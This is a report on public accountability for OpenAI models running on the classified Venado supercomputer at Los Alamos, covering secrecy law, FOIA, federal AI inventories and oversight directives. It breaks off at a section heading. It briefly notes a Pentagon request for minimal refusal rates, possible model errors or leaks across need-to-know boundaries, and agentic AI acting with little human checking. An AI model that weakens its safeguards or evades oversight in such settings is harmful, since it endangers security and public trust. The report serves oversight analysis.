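# Public accountability for frontier AI in classified US nuclear weapons programs

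## How the US nuclear weapons program is run and kept secret

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads. On August 28, 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, was running reasoning models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Earlier that year, Venado had moved to a classified network, which the government has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the public internet. OpenAI's models are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually built by a commercial company.

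People outside the nuclear weapons program have only a few ways to find out what a frontier AI model does in it. They can read announcements and official inventories, request records, wait for an audit or a congressional hearing, or look at what the AI company publishes. How much they learn depends largely on arrangements that are decades older than frontier AI. Private companies run the laboratories, and a special law makes knowledge about nuclear weapons secret by default.

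Outsiders can examine the American case because NNSA announced it. Eight other countries have nuclear weapons, and any of them could run similar models in its weapons laboratories without announcing it.

### Who does the work

The United States has observed a moratorium on explosive nuclear testing since 1992, so NNSA uses experiments and computer simulations to judge the condition of its warheads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this system in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) and includes artificial intelligence among the computing methods that NNSA uses to design, certify and assess weapons. "Artificial intelligence" here includes much more than commercial chatbots, such as statistical models that laboratories train on their own simulation data, so a government document that mentions AI at a weapons laboratory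 may not be about a frontier model.

Three laboratories are mainly responsible for designing the weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, which has sites in both states, engineers most of the non-nuclear parts. Four plants produce materials and components, and a site in Nevada hosts experiments. The government owns all eight facilities, but contractors employ about 59,000 of the people who work there. NNSA's federal workforce, which is supposed to oversee the contractors, had fallen to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal 2026, from 1,991 five quarters earlier, according to GAO figures in Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12%*. That is roughly one federal employee for every 34 contractor employees.

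An operating contractor is the private or university-led company that runs a government-owned laboratory for NNSA. Triad National Security, LLC, has run Los Alamos since 2018, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022). Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs Livermore, according to *Complex PEPs PERs*, a page on contractor evaluations by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. In November 2026 NNSA extended the subsidiary's contract by up to ten years, to April 2037, without inviting other bids. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

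These companies also handle procurement, along with most other day-to-day activities, and use subcontracts to get work done, according to a GAO review of smaller construction projects at NNSA's sites. If they buy software the same way, the license for an AI model at a weapons laboratory may well be an agreement between two companies, with no federal signature. NNSA's 2025 announcement of a partnership between Los Alamos and OpenAI did not name the licensee.

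How easily the public can obtain a contract depends partly on who the buyer is. The Department of Energy's page of frequently requested NNSA documents lists each site's operating contracts and their modifications, performance evaluations, and the letters that set each contractor's fee, back to fiscal 2019. The page has no heading for subcontracts. Someone who wants one could file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. The department's rules extend FOIA to records held by a contractor if the contract makes them government property. But under the department's standard contract clause, contractors have owned most of their procurement files, so a request for a license that Triad had signed could fail even if its contents were not secret.

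Oversight can also weaken as work passes down this chain. NNSA requires its contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven contractors that GAO asked for a 2022 audit did not believe their contracts required this, FedScoop reported in *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. The finding did not concern AI, and NNSA may have corrected the problem since. Still, an AI company that supplied a laboratory through its operating contractor would be this kind of subcontractor.

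### Information that is secret from the start

For most government secrets, an official with the authority to classify has judged that disclosure would damage national security and marked the document accordingly. The president sets the rules for these decisions by executive order (currently Executive Order 13526).

Nuclear weapons information is treated differently because it is secret from the moment it exists. It falls under Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Code of Federal Regulations defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. New information of this kind is "born classified", meaning that it counts as Restricted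 Data until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules otherwise. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* applies the phrase to all the atomic-energy information of the wartime Manhattan Project, and adds that nobody gave the principles much thought until officials began to consider releasing some of it.

The definition of Restricted Data applies to facts, whatever their source or medium, and the regulation expressly covers electronic data, at rest or in transit. So if a model answers an engineer's question with new information about how a warhead behaves, the answer is presumably Restricted Data as soon as it appears, even though no official has reviewed it. The same would be true of the question if it contained design details. Logs of such conversations would probably be among the last records that anyone outside the program could read.

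Most classified documents become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency secures an exemption, but the regulation prohibits automatic declassification of anything that contains Restricted Data. "Formerly Restricted Data", a related category for information about the military use of nuclear weapons, is also still classified, despite its name.

Many facts about AI at a weapons laboratory do not look like Restricted Data. The name of a model, the number of employees with accounts and the price of the license are not, on their face, data about the design of a weapon. An official could still classify such facts under the executive order. The regulation also allows classification by compilation, where individually harmless facts reveal something sensitive when combined. But these are judgments that officials can be asked to defend. The regulation has a procedure for challenging classification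 decisions, and it bars officials from using the Restricted Data label to hide violations of law or to spare an organization embarrassment.

The government may also keep unclassified information from the public when a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting it. Typical examples of this "controlled unclassified information" are security plans, export-controlled technical data and companies' proprietary material in government files. The Atomic Energy Act protects one type, unclassified controlled nuclear information, which includes details of how nuclear facilities are guarded. These controls are much looser than classification. People need a lawful government purpose to read the information, but not a security clearance, and the label alone is not a legal ground for refusing a FOIA request.

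### Who may see it

To read classified information, a person ordinarily needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know", which means that the person's official work requires that information. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear secrets. The higher one, called Q, is required for access to Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data. Even with a Q clearance, a designer cannot browse the files of a program he or she does not work on.

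Members of Congress, however, do not undergo a clearance investigation, because their office entitles them to classified information. In practice, agencies tend to brief the committees that authorize and fund the program. Congressional staff do need clearances, so a member whose aides lack the right one has to take in a technical briefing alone and cannot discuss it with them afterwards.

Auditors who work for GAO or the Energy Department's inspector general can hold clearances and have legal powers to obtain records. The inspector general audits and investigates the department from inside it but is legally independent. Anything these auditors publish must first pass a classification review.

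Independent researchers have no comparable right. A university expert can get a clearance if the government wants their advice, but then cannot publish freely. Leaks are of limited help because, under the department's "no comment" policy, people with access may not confirm or deny classified information that has already become public.

### What FOIA leaves out

FOIA obliges agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies, and to release whatever part of a document they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. For AI in weapons work, these exemptions matter most:

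- Exemption 1 covers information that an official has properly classified under the executive order.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Agencies use it for Restricted Data, with the Atomic Energy Act as the statute, and also for unclassified controlled nuclear information.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside, such as an AI company's prices or technical documentation.

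Under Exemption 3, a judge mostly asks whether the information falls within the statute, so a requester has little room to argue that releasing it would do no harm. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. An agency will normally notify the AI company before releasing such material, and the company can object or sue. The agency could therefore black out most of the informative pages of a contract that contains no nuclear secrets.

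### What the model's maker can see

A company that runs an ordinary commercial AI service knows more than anyone else about how people use its model, because the model runs on computers the company controls. Its staff can screen requests for signs of misuse, investigate suspicious accounts and cut them off, and publish what they find. On a classified network, the company can lose most of these abilities. If the model runs on a government machine with no connection to the company, the prompts and answers stay on that machine, and employees are not allowed to see them without the right clearance and a need to know. The company can still set limits on use in its contract, but it may have to rely on the laboratory to report violations. How much the company can see depends on the contract terms, which might let it station cleared staff at the laboratory or provide for some form of reporting.

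### What would count as accountability

A disclosure about AI in the weapons program is useful to the extent that it informs people about scope, safeguards or incidents. Scope means which models the laboratories use, how many people use them, on which systems and for what kinds of work. Safeguards are the tests, limits, reviews and monitoring that apply to a model and its users. An incident is an event in which a model or its use caused, or nearly caused, harm, a security breach or an unauthorized action. Agencies write announcements to publicize good news, so an announcement may well be informative about scope but contain nothing about safeguards or incidents.

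Public accounts also have to be timely, because AI companies replace their leading models within months, and an account that arrives two years late may describe systems the laboratories no longer run. Someone without a stake in the answer has to be able to check these accounts. When NNSA, an operating contractor or an AI company vouches for its own safeguards, the claim may be true, but readers have no way to tell.

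Accountability also depends on who receives the information. The public can use only what is unclassified and published, which is often too little for independent researchers. A statement that a model passed its safety tests is useless to them unless they know what the tests were and how the model did. Congress can get far more through classified briefings and its control of the budget. A classified briefing may hold an agency accountable to a committee, but voters and scientists learn nothing from it and cannot judge whether the committee asked good questions.

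This congressional route became less certain on November 20, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14438. The order directs federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch, according to National Law Review's *A Highwire Act*. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that either of them considers covered by executive privilege (the president's power to keep certain deliberations confidential). The order applies to all contractors and subcontractors, tens of thousands of businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). On its face, that includes the companies that run the weapons laboratories and any AI company that sells to them.

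The White House presented the order as a defense against lawmakers who harass private companies, and warned that contractors who disobey could lose their contracts. National Law Review says it is still unclear what qualifies as a "request", how a main contractor should handle its subcontractors, and whether the government will actually terminate contracts for violations. It also reports that commentators expect lawsuits, including over Congress's power to issue and enforce subpoenas. Until official guidance or a court settles these points, a committee that writes to Triad about its use of AI cannot count on getting an answer without White House review.

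## OpenAI's models at Los Alamos: what announcements and press visits disclosed

Most of what the public knows about frontier models in the weapons program comes from a few press releases and one reporter's visit to Los Alamos. These sources are about Venado, the supercomputer the laboratory inaugurated in April 2024.

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's "latest o-series models" on the Venado supercomputer and move it to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. The o-series was OpenAI's line of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), posted the same day, OpenAI wrote that it would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model".

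Los Alamos and OpenAI gave the same six examples of what the models could do: treat disease, develop energy resources, protect the power grid, detect biological and cyber threats, explore fundamental physics and speed up basic science. The examples did not include maintaining warheads, and Los Alamos's text did not mention nuclear weapons. OpenAI mentioned them in a separate paragraph about the laboratories' work on "nuclear security", which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. That description sounds more like arms control or guarding plutonium than designing and maintaining warheads.

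It was also hard to tell who OpenAI's customer was. OpenAI wrote that it had signed an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories", a group of 17 institutions under various contractors. Los Alamos called the arrangement a partnership. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) described it as a deal with the government. Anyone requesting the contract would have had to guess which party held it.

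### What changed by August

The next official news came on August 28, 2025, when NNSA and the laboratory published almost the same text about Venado. The one substantive difference was that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the machine was running "OpenAI's latest o3 reasoning model", while NNSA wrote "o-series reasoning models". Neither explained the difference. The name is presumably not secret, since the laboratory published it and has left it on its website, and NNSA's vaguer wording may only reflect an editor's preference. Still, someone who read only NNSA's version would not have learned which model the weapons laboratories were using.

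The description of the work had also changed. In January, Los Alamos wrote that the national laboratories used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", and gave energy, new materials and quantum algorithms as examples. In August there were still "hundreds of applications", but they were now described as spanning "scientific and national security missions". This figure covers OpenAI's models across all the national laboratories, including ordinary unclassified use, so it doesn't measure how much classified work Venado does.

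The August text listed two specific future uses for Venado: studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The first concerns weapons because warhead cores contain plutonium, which changes over the decades, and the laboratories have to judge how long old cores will keep working. The text also listed "other pressing national security research areas", which could include almost anything.

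Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, added that the agency was using its computers to help bring AI into the analysis of diagnostic data, the design of experiments and the running of its facilities. She was talking about AI in general and did not say that OpenAI's models did any of this.

### When did the model reach classified data?

Public sources disagree about when Venado moved to a classified network. In May 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) described the move as under way. Mark Chadwick, a senior laboratory manager, said in the same text that it had "happened quickly" because of the pace of innovation in AI. A laboratory newsletter of June 11, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), still put the move in the future, but its editors had copied the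 January announcement, so it is weak evidence that the move had not yet happened. In late August the laboratory and NNSA dated the move to "earlier this year", and Vox later dated it to August.

At an online town hall on December 3, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, mentioned that Venado "is being moved" to a classified environment, according to Laskey's *At LANL AI Is The Future* in the Los Alamos Daily Post. The quoted words are Laskey's paraphrase, and she may have got the tense wrong.

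These accounts could all be roughly right if the move took months. Engineers might have started disconnecting Venado from open networks in the spring, and officials might have approved it for classified work only in the summer. The date matters for judging safeguards. Vox reported that OpenAI delivered the model in May. If Venado joined the classified network in August, staff had about three months to test the model on open science and find its weaknesses before giving it nuclear secrets. They had no such trial period on that machine if the move was complete by May. Nobody has published a chronology that settles the date.

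### The Vox visit

In January 2026 Joshua Keating, a senior correspondent at Vox, toured the computing center at Los Alamos and interviewed several managers and scientists. Vox published his account, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, on April 2. The Outrider Foundation, which works on nuclear issues, was a partner in the story, and Keating disclosed that Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

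He reports that in May 2025 OpenAI brought the model's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. So Venado runs its own copy of o3, cut off from OpenAI's servers. The company cannot shut that copy down remotely, and an upgrade would presumably require another delivery.

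OpenAI made a very different arrangement with the Pentagon in 2026. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep cleared employees involved, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. OpenAI argued that these terms made its limits on military use easier to enforce. If so, the same limits would be harder to enforce on Venado, unless the Los Alamos contract compensates in some other way.

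Vox also gave the first public hint of how much people use the model. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high performance computing, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories chat with the model from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT.

Vox printed no figures from Grider, so "overwhelming" could describe a few hundred users or most of a laboratory with some 18,000 employees. "Dependent" is more informative. When people depend on a tool, suspending it after something goes wrong disrupts their work, and they may check its answers less carefully.

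Keating could not test any of this because officials did not let him question the model. That was to be expected on a machine full of classified data, but the laboratory could have shown him the same model, with the same settings, on an unclassified computer. An outsider could then have seen whether it refuses questions about weapons. Instead, his readers had to rely on what the staff told him. He also had not seen the delivery, which took place eight months before his visit.

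Laboratory officials spoke more openly to Keating about weapons than they had in the press releases. According to Vox, the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network for weapons research, which cut off a number of unclassified projects. Grider described simulations in which scientists "take a weapon and give it the disease that we want", then blow it up in a thousand different ways. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, talked about using AI on the laboratory's secret data to improve weapons as well as check them. He suggested a high explosive that would not go off if dropped, or one without toxic ingredients, and components that would be cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture.

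It is uncertain how much of this involves OpenAI's model. Supercomputers have simulated nuclear explosions for decades using physics programs that contain no language model, and Grider's description fits those programs well. Lang's examples were questions about what AI might do ("Could we make a new high explosive..."). Vox also reported that data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests is now training data for AI, but did not say whether the laboratory trains OpenAI's model on it or uses it for smaller models of its own. The visit shows that weapons research was the purpose of the move and that managers have broad ambitions for AI, but not that o3 has contributed to any particular change in a warhead.

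### OpenAI's review of use cases

OpenAI made one promise about safeguards when it announced the deal. It wrote that the partnership would support the nuclear security work, which it called "highly consequential", with "careful and selective review of use cases". In the same sentence, it promised consultations on AI safety and mentioned OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

The sentence could mean that OpenAI's cleared researchers both review the uses and advise on safety, or that they only advise and the laboratory does the reviewing. OpenAI also did not say whether the reviewers can reject a use, or whether they review it again once work has begun.

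The promise may not cover warheads. It applies to the nuclear security work OpenAI had just described, and that description left out the design and maintenance of American weapons. OpenAI may have meant to include them. If it didn't, the most sensitive work on Venado falls outside the only review the company has promised in public.

Everyday use would also be hard to review in practice. A reviewer can assess a proposed project, such as using the model to summarize reports on plutonium aging, but scientists with a chatbot on their desktops use it for whatever comes up that day. If demand was as heavy as Grider said, reviewers could hardly have looked at every question in advance. They could have reviewed broad categories of use and then checked a sample of conversations. That would take cleared people with access to the logs, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said that such people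 exist.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any result of the review. Kevin Weil, then its product chief, visited Los Alamos on the day of the August announcement, and his statement in the press release was about speeding up science. That December, the company signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy on further cooperation and published a long account of its work with the laboratories, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). The post covers Venado in a short paragraph about "complex scientific and national research challenges". It does not give a model version or mention weapons or the review. OpenAI wrote that it had been learning where its models "fall short" in the laboratories' work, but it gave no examples from Venado.

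OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory have published safety research when the work was unclassified. In a biology study the laboratory has described, OpenAI supplied the models and the laboratory designed the experiments, which included having E. coli produce insulin. They found that AI can help novices carry out complex biological procedures, for harmful purposes as well as good ones. The laboratory named the board that approved the study and the program that paid for it. A review of classified uses could not be this open, because the tasks may be secret. But disclosing how many proposals the reviewers considered and how many they rejected would probably reveal little about weapon design.

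### A research tool or a weapons controller

Officials at Los Alamos think outsiders worry about the wrong thing. Bob Webster, the deputy director of weapons, told Keating, "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all." Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called AI "just more math". Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the AI office, said he and his colleagues don't discuss how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe.

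On the narrow question of control, Webster is very likely right. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons but does not launch them. The president decides whether to use them, and the military carries out the order through systems separate from the laboratory's research computers. Nothing in the public record connects Venado to those systems. Keating made the same distinction in a July 2026 podcast, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026). The former commanders of US nuclear forces he had interviewed were adamant that a human should stay in charge of any launch. By the end of his reporting, he worried less about AI seizing the weapons and more about people using them on AI's advice. That danger lies mainly in military warning and planning systems outside the laboratories.

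But a research tool can do harm in more ordinary ways. A model might misread data on an aging component or introduce a subtle mistake into simulation code, and an engineer might not notice. It might also combine information from several projects for someone who has a need to know about only one. Weapons scientists are used to checking each other's calculations and would probably catch most such errors. Neither the officials who spoke to Vox nor any press release has described how scientists check the model's answers.

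### Newer models and bigger computers

It is unclear whether Venado still runs o3. Laskey's report on the December 2025 town hall mentions "ChatGPT advanced models", and OpenAI's post from the same month mentions "advanced reasoning models". In April 2026, Vox named only the model that had arrived in May 2025. OpenAI has released much more capable models since then, so whether the laboratory has upgraded matters a great deal.

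Los Alamos has been more forthcoming about its next computers, although the dates have shifted. In August 2025, it planned to add one AI machine for basic science in 2026. In October, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two machines, both due to operate in 2027 if Congress funded them. Mission would replace the Crossroads supercomputer and do only classified work, while Vision would be open to unclassified research. Keating then reported in Vox that they would debut in the summer of 2026. In July 2026, however, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) put full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Only a first test server was due that summer, with an early part of Mission, called Starlight, to follow later in the year. Keating may have heard about the test equipment and taken it for the whole machines.

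The July announcement gives many hardware specifications, including that each new graphics processor should deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. It also says that the computers will run "agentic AI", which the laboratory defines as systems that complete tasks in a self-directed way. This could change what safeguards have to do. A scientist reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent might write a simulation, run it, and use the result to choose the next one, with a person checking the work only at the end. The laboratory did not say what agents would be allowed to do on Mission, or which company's models would power them.

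NNSA (2026) did not do so in its own release either, and instead linked the machines to the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. Two weeks earlier, NNSA (2026) had announced a cloud computing environment for secret nuclear weapons data, set up with Amazon Web Services. Venado may therefore not remain the only place where a commercial model could work with such data.

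### Questions with and without public answers

The table sets out what the announcements and the Vox visit disclosed about the model on Venado. One of its questions concerns the model's refusals. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, probably including requests for help with nuclear weapons. A model that refused to discuss warheads would be of little use to the people who maintain them, so OpenAI or the laboratory may have made it refuse less. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon has asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" in a military tool. Whether anyone made a similar request for Venado is unknown.

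| Question | Public answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model? | Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Number not disclosed. | Los Alamos National Laboratory; Vox |
| For what tasks? | Plutonium aging, biological guardrails and weapons research. No list of projects. | Los Alamos National Laboratory; Vox |
| Which model version? | o3 in August 2025. Later upgrades not disclosed. | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
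| Did anyone change its refusal settings? | Not disclosed | None |
| What tests did it pass before classified use? | Not disclosed | None |
| Which uses has the review rejected? | Not disclosed | None |
| What errors have users found? | Not disclosed | None |
| Have there been any incidents? | Not disclosed | None |
| What does it cost? | Not disclosed | None |
| Who can suspend its use? | Not disclosed | None |
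| What can OpenAI see? | Cleared staff were to advise on safety. Access to conversations not disclosed. | OpenAI |

Almost everything disclosed in the announcements and press visits concerns the scope of the models' use. The only information about safeguards is OpenAI's promise, and there is none about incidents, so readers cannot tell whether a year passed without problems or the problems stayed secret.

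Some of the missing information may be classified, but officials have not said so. At his December town hall, Mason explained that the laboratory could no longer report how many plutonium cores it was making because that number is now classified. No one at NNSA, the laboratory or OpenAI has given a comparable reason for not disclosing how many people use the model, what it costs or who can turn it off.

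## The Energy Department's AI inventory and the Genesis Mission's reporting duties

NNSA, Los Alamos and OpenAI chose what to announce about Venado. Federal agencies have less choice about the inventory of their AI uses, which they must compile at least once a year and, for the most part, publish. Congress wrote this duty into law in 2022, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, works out the details. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an OMB memorandum dated April 3, 2025, sets the current rules.

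The memorandum exempts the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which deploys nuclear warheads, from the inventory. It does not exempt the Energy Department, which builds the warheads. But the Energy Department can leave out most of its weapons work under exceptions that have little to do with how sensitive a particular fact is.

### What an entry contains

Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency that lists a use of AI describes the problem it wants to solve, the benefits it expects and what the system produces. It also gives the start date, the responsible office, the vendor (if it bought the system) and the data used to train or test the model.

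Agencies must answer extra questions about fully deployed "high-impact" AI systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They must say whether they tested the system before deployment, whether anyone reviewed it independently, and whether it has monitoring, operator training and a fail-safe. Most of these questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without describing the tests or the results. The inventory has no fields for the number of users, price, model version or incidents.

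One entry in the department's AI inventory covers software from Dataminr, a company that sells real-time alerts. The department uses it to learn about incidents around NNSA sites and other department locations, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026). The entry gave the vendor, the start date (January 2025), the type of AI (natural language processing) and the main benefit (faster emergency reporting). The department also volunteered that it was using AI "in place of a large team". That is a fair amount of information about scope, although the tool had been running for about a year when the inventory came out.

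The department's inventory entry gave no information about how it limits the tool's risks, and the department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Agencies must answer the risk questions only for deployed uses that they themselves have judged high-impact, so officials may have decided that this one was not, even though a missed alert near a plant that handles plutonium could affect safety. Or they may not have finished putting the required safeguards in place, which agencies had until April 3, 2026, to do. The outside experts FedScoop consulted mostly warned about this kind of tool in general terms.

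Agencies can report even less about everyday chatbot use. OMB lists 20 common uses of commercial AI that an agency may simply certify as present, including drafting documents, summarizing reports, writing code and searching for agency information. An office where hundreds of people use a frontier model all day for these tasks could therefore appear as a few lines. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* gives slightly more detail, with a second spreadsheet that estimates the number of licenses for each category of use. These estimates cover the whole department, so they do not isolate the nuclear weapons program, but nobody has given a similar estimate for Venado.

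### Why Venado can stay off the list

Agencies do not have to inventory AI that is part of a national security system. The legal definition of that term includes any computer system that an agency must protect at all times under the rules for classified information. Venado has almost certainly met that definition since it joined the classified network.

This exception covers any use on a classified computer, even one that is public knowledge. Los Alamos has already announced that Venado ran o3, for example, but the department has no duty to list this in the inventory. For unclassified systems, OMB lets an agency withhold only the details it cannot release and requires it to publish the rest of the entry. An agency also may not withhold a use to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. These limits don't apply to uses that the exception keeps out of the inventory. The exception also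 covers the version that agencies send to OMB, so OMB itself may have no list of the frontier models on classified computers.

The inventory can also omit unclassified AI work at the weapons laboratories, which do a great deal of research. It excludes AI that an agency uses for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular application for the agency, the agency has approved the AI for transition into its operations, or the AI already influences decisions about individuals.

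The legal definition of "agency", which OMB quotes in a footnote, may also exclude the weapons laboratories from the inventory. It leaves out government-owned facilities that contractors operate, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities", and Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia fit that description. But the memorandum covers AI that someone develops, uses or acquires on an agency's behalf, and one could argue that an operating contractor does nearly everything on NNSA's behalf. The department is free to list the laboratories' uses, but a laboratory that wanted to stay out would have a decent legal argument. The number of NNSA entries is therefore a poor guide to how much AI the weapons program uses.

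Secrecy alone does not explain all this. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page on national security, NNSA uses AI "surrogate models", which approximate slower physics simulations, in its work on the stockpile. The department evidently believes it can describe some weapons-related AI in general terms without doing harm, but it does so on a promotional web page, where it chooses which questions to answer.

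### The 2024 rules for national security systems

For a while, separate rules covered the systems that the inventory leaves out. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum usually called NSM-25, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the rules, which the energy secretary and other officials had to carry out.

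The framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, it required a written risk assessment, realistic testing, an independent evaluation where practicable, operator training, steps to reduce overreliance on the AI, and regular monitoring. A department's chief AI officer could waive any of these requirements for up to a year at a time.

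Most of the reporting went upward. Each year a department had to send an inventory of its high-impact uses, with their risks and how it was managing them, to the president's national security adviser. The public would get three things:

- the total number of waivers each year, and how many were still active
- a list of any high-impact or prohibited categories that the department had added, possibly with a classified annex
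- a report at least once a year from the officials who oversaw the department's AI, unclassified "to the greatest extent practicable" and public as far as the law and the protection of secrets allowed

The same officials also had to document misuse, incidents and lessons learned. If they had included even a summary of that work in the yearly report, the public would have had a regular source of information on safeguards and incidents in classified AI.

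It is doubtful that this would have worked for Venado. Departments had to start applying the safeguards by late April 2025, and OpenAI delivered its model in May, so the timing was right. But the framework's nuclear category covered materials and devices "at risk of being unintentionally weaponizable", which is a poor description of a deliberate weapons program. A broader clause covered AI whose output served as a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security or safety. A judgment that an aging warhead still works might qualify, while a summary of old reports probably would not. The framework also had its own exception for basic and applied research. NNSA could have left Venado out of its high-impact inventory with some justification, and outsiders could not have sued, because the framework gave them no enforceable rights.

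The question became moot on June 5, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors.

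The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both within 90 days. They were due in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether officials met the deadline. The memorandum does not specify who should receive the reports or whether anyone should publish them. It calls for as much consistency as appropriate with OMB's rules for ordinary systems, so the policy could in theory include an inventory with a public version. It also envisages publishing the government's methods for testing AI in national security work, "where appropriate", which would let researchers judge the tests even without the results.

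Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Venado already meets this condition, because OpenAI has no connection to the copy of o3 running there. The rule prevents a vendor from switching off a tool during a crisis. But a company that discovered a serious flaw in its model would have to persuade the government to act, and the public might never hear of the exchange.

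Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as one of two directives that mark a more cautious stance, after the administration had given AI companies a relatively free hand. The memorandum itself settles very little about public reporting, which depends almost entirely on the replacement policy.

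### The department's policy on generative AI

The Energy Department also has its own rules, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved on December 29, 2025. They cover AI that produces text, code, images and similar content, a category that includes every frontier model discussed so far. Several would suit a weapons laboratory well. Users must check outputs as thoroughly as the risk requires, and they remain responsible for any they rely on. They must label direct AI outputs that have legal or binding effect. If they are unsure whether a prompt contains classified information, they must ask a classification official before they type it in.

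However, the policy binds the department's own offices and staff, not its contractors, whose use of generative AI "remains governed by existing policies", such as federal cybersecurity law, OMB directives and the department's standing orders. The policy also does not cover generative AI in national security systems. So it applies to a federal official in NNSA's Los Alamos office who drafts a memo with an unclassified chatbot, but not to a weapons designer who uses o3 on Venado, because the designer, like most people at NNSA's sites, works for a contractor and the computer is classified.

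The designer must still follow rules, some of which may be strict. Existing orders on handling classified data apply to chatbots as they do to other software. But the department wrote most of these rules before computers could answer questions about warheads, and it evidently thought that generative AI needed more than these rules.

The policy's reporting duties are modest. If the chief AI officer waives one of OMB's safeguards for a high-impact use, the department must tell OMB and publish a redacted summary. Staff must report to the chief AI officer any unanticipated incident "with a legal or binding significant effect". The wording is hard to interpret, but it seems to exclude near misses, such as a model's mistake in simulation code that someone catches. The policy does not require the chief AI officer to publish the incident reports.

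The most useful line for people who file records requests may be the acknowledgment that prompts and answers can be federal records, and so subject to FOIA. It could help them learn how NNSA's federal staff use an unclassified chatbot, but it would help much less with contractors' conversations or anything on Venado.

### The Genesis Mission

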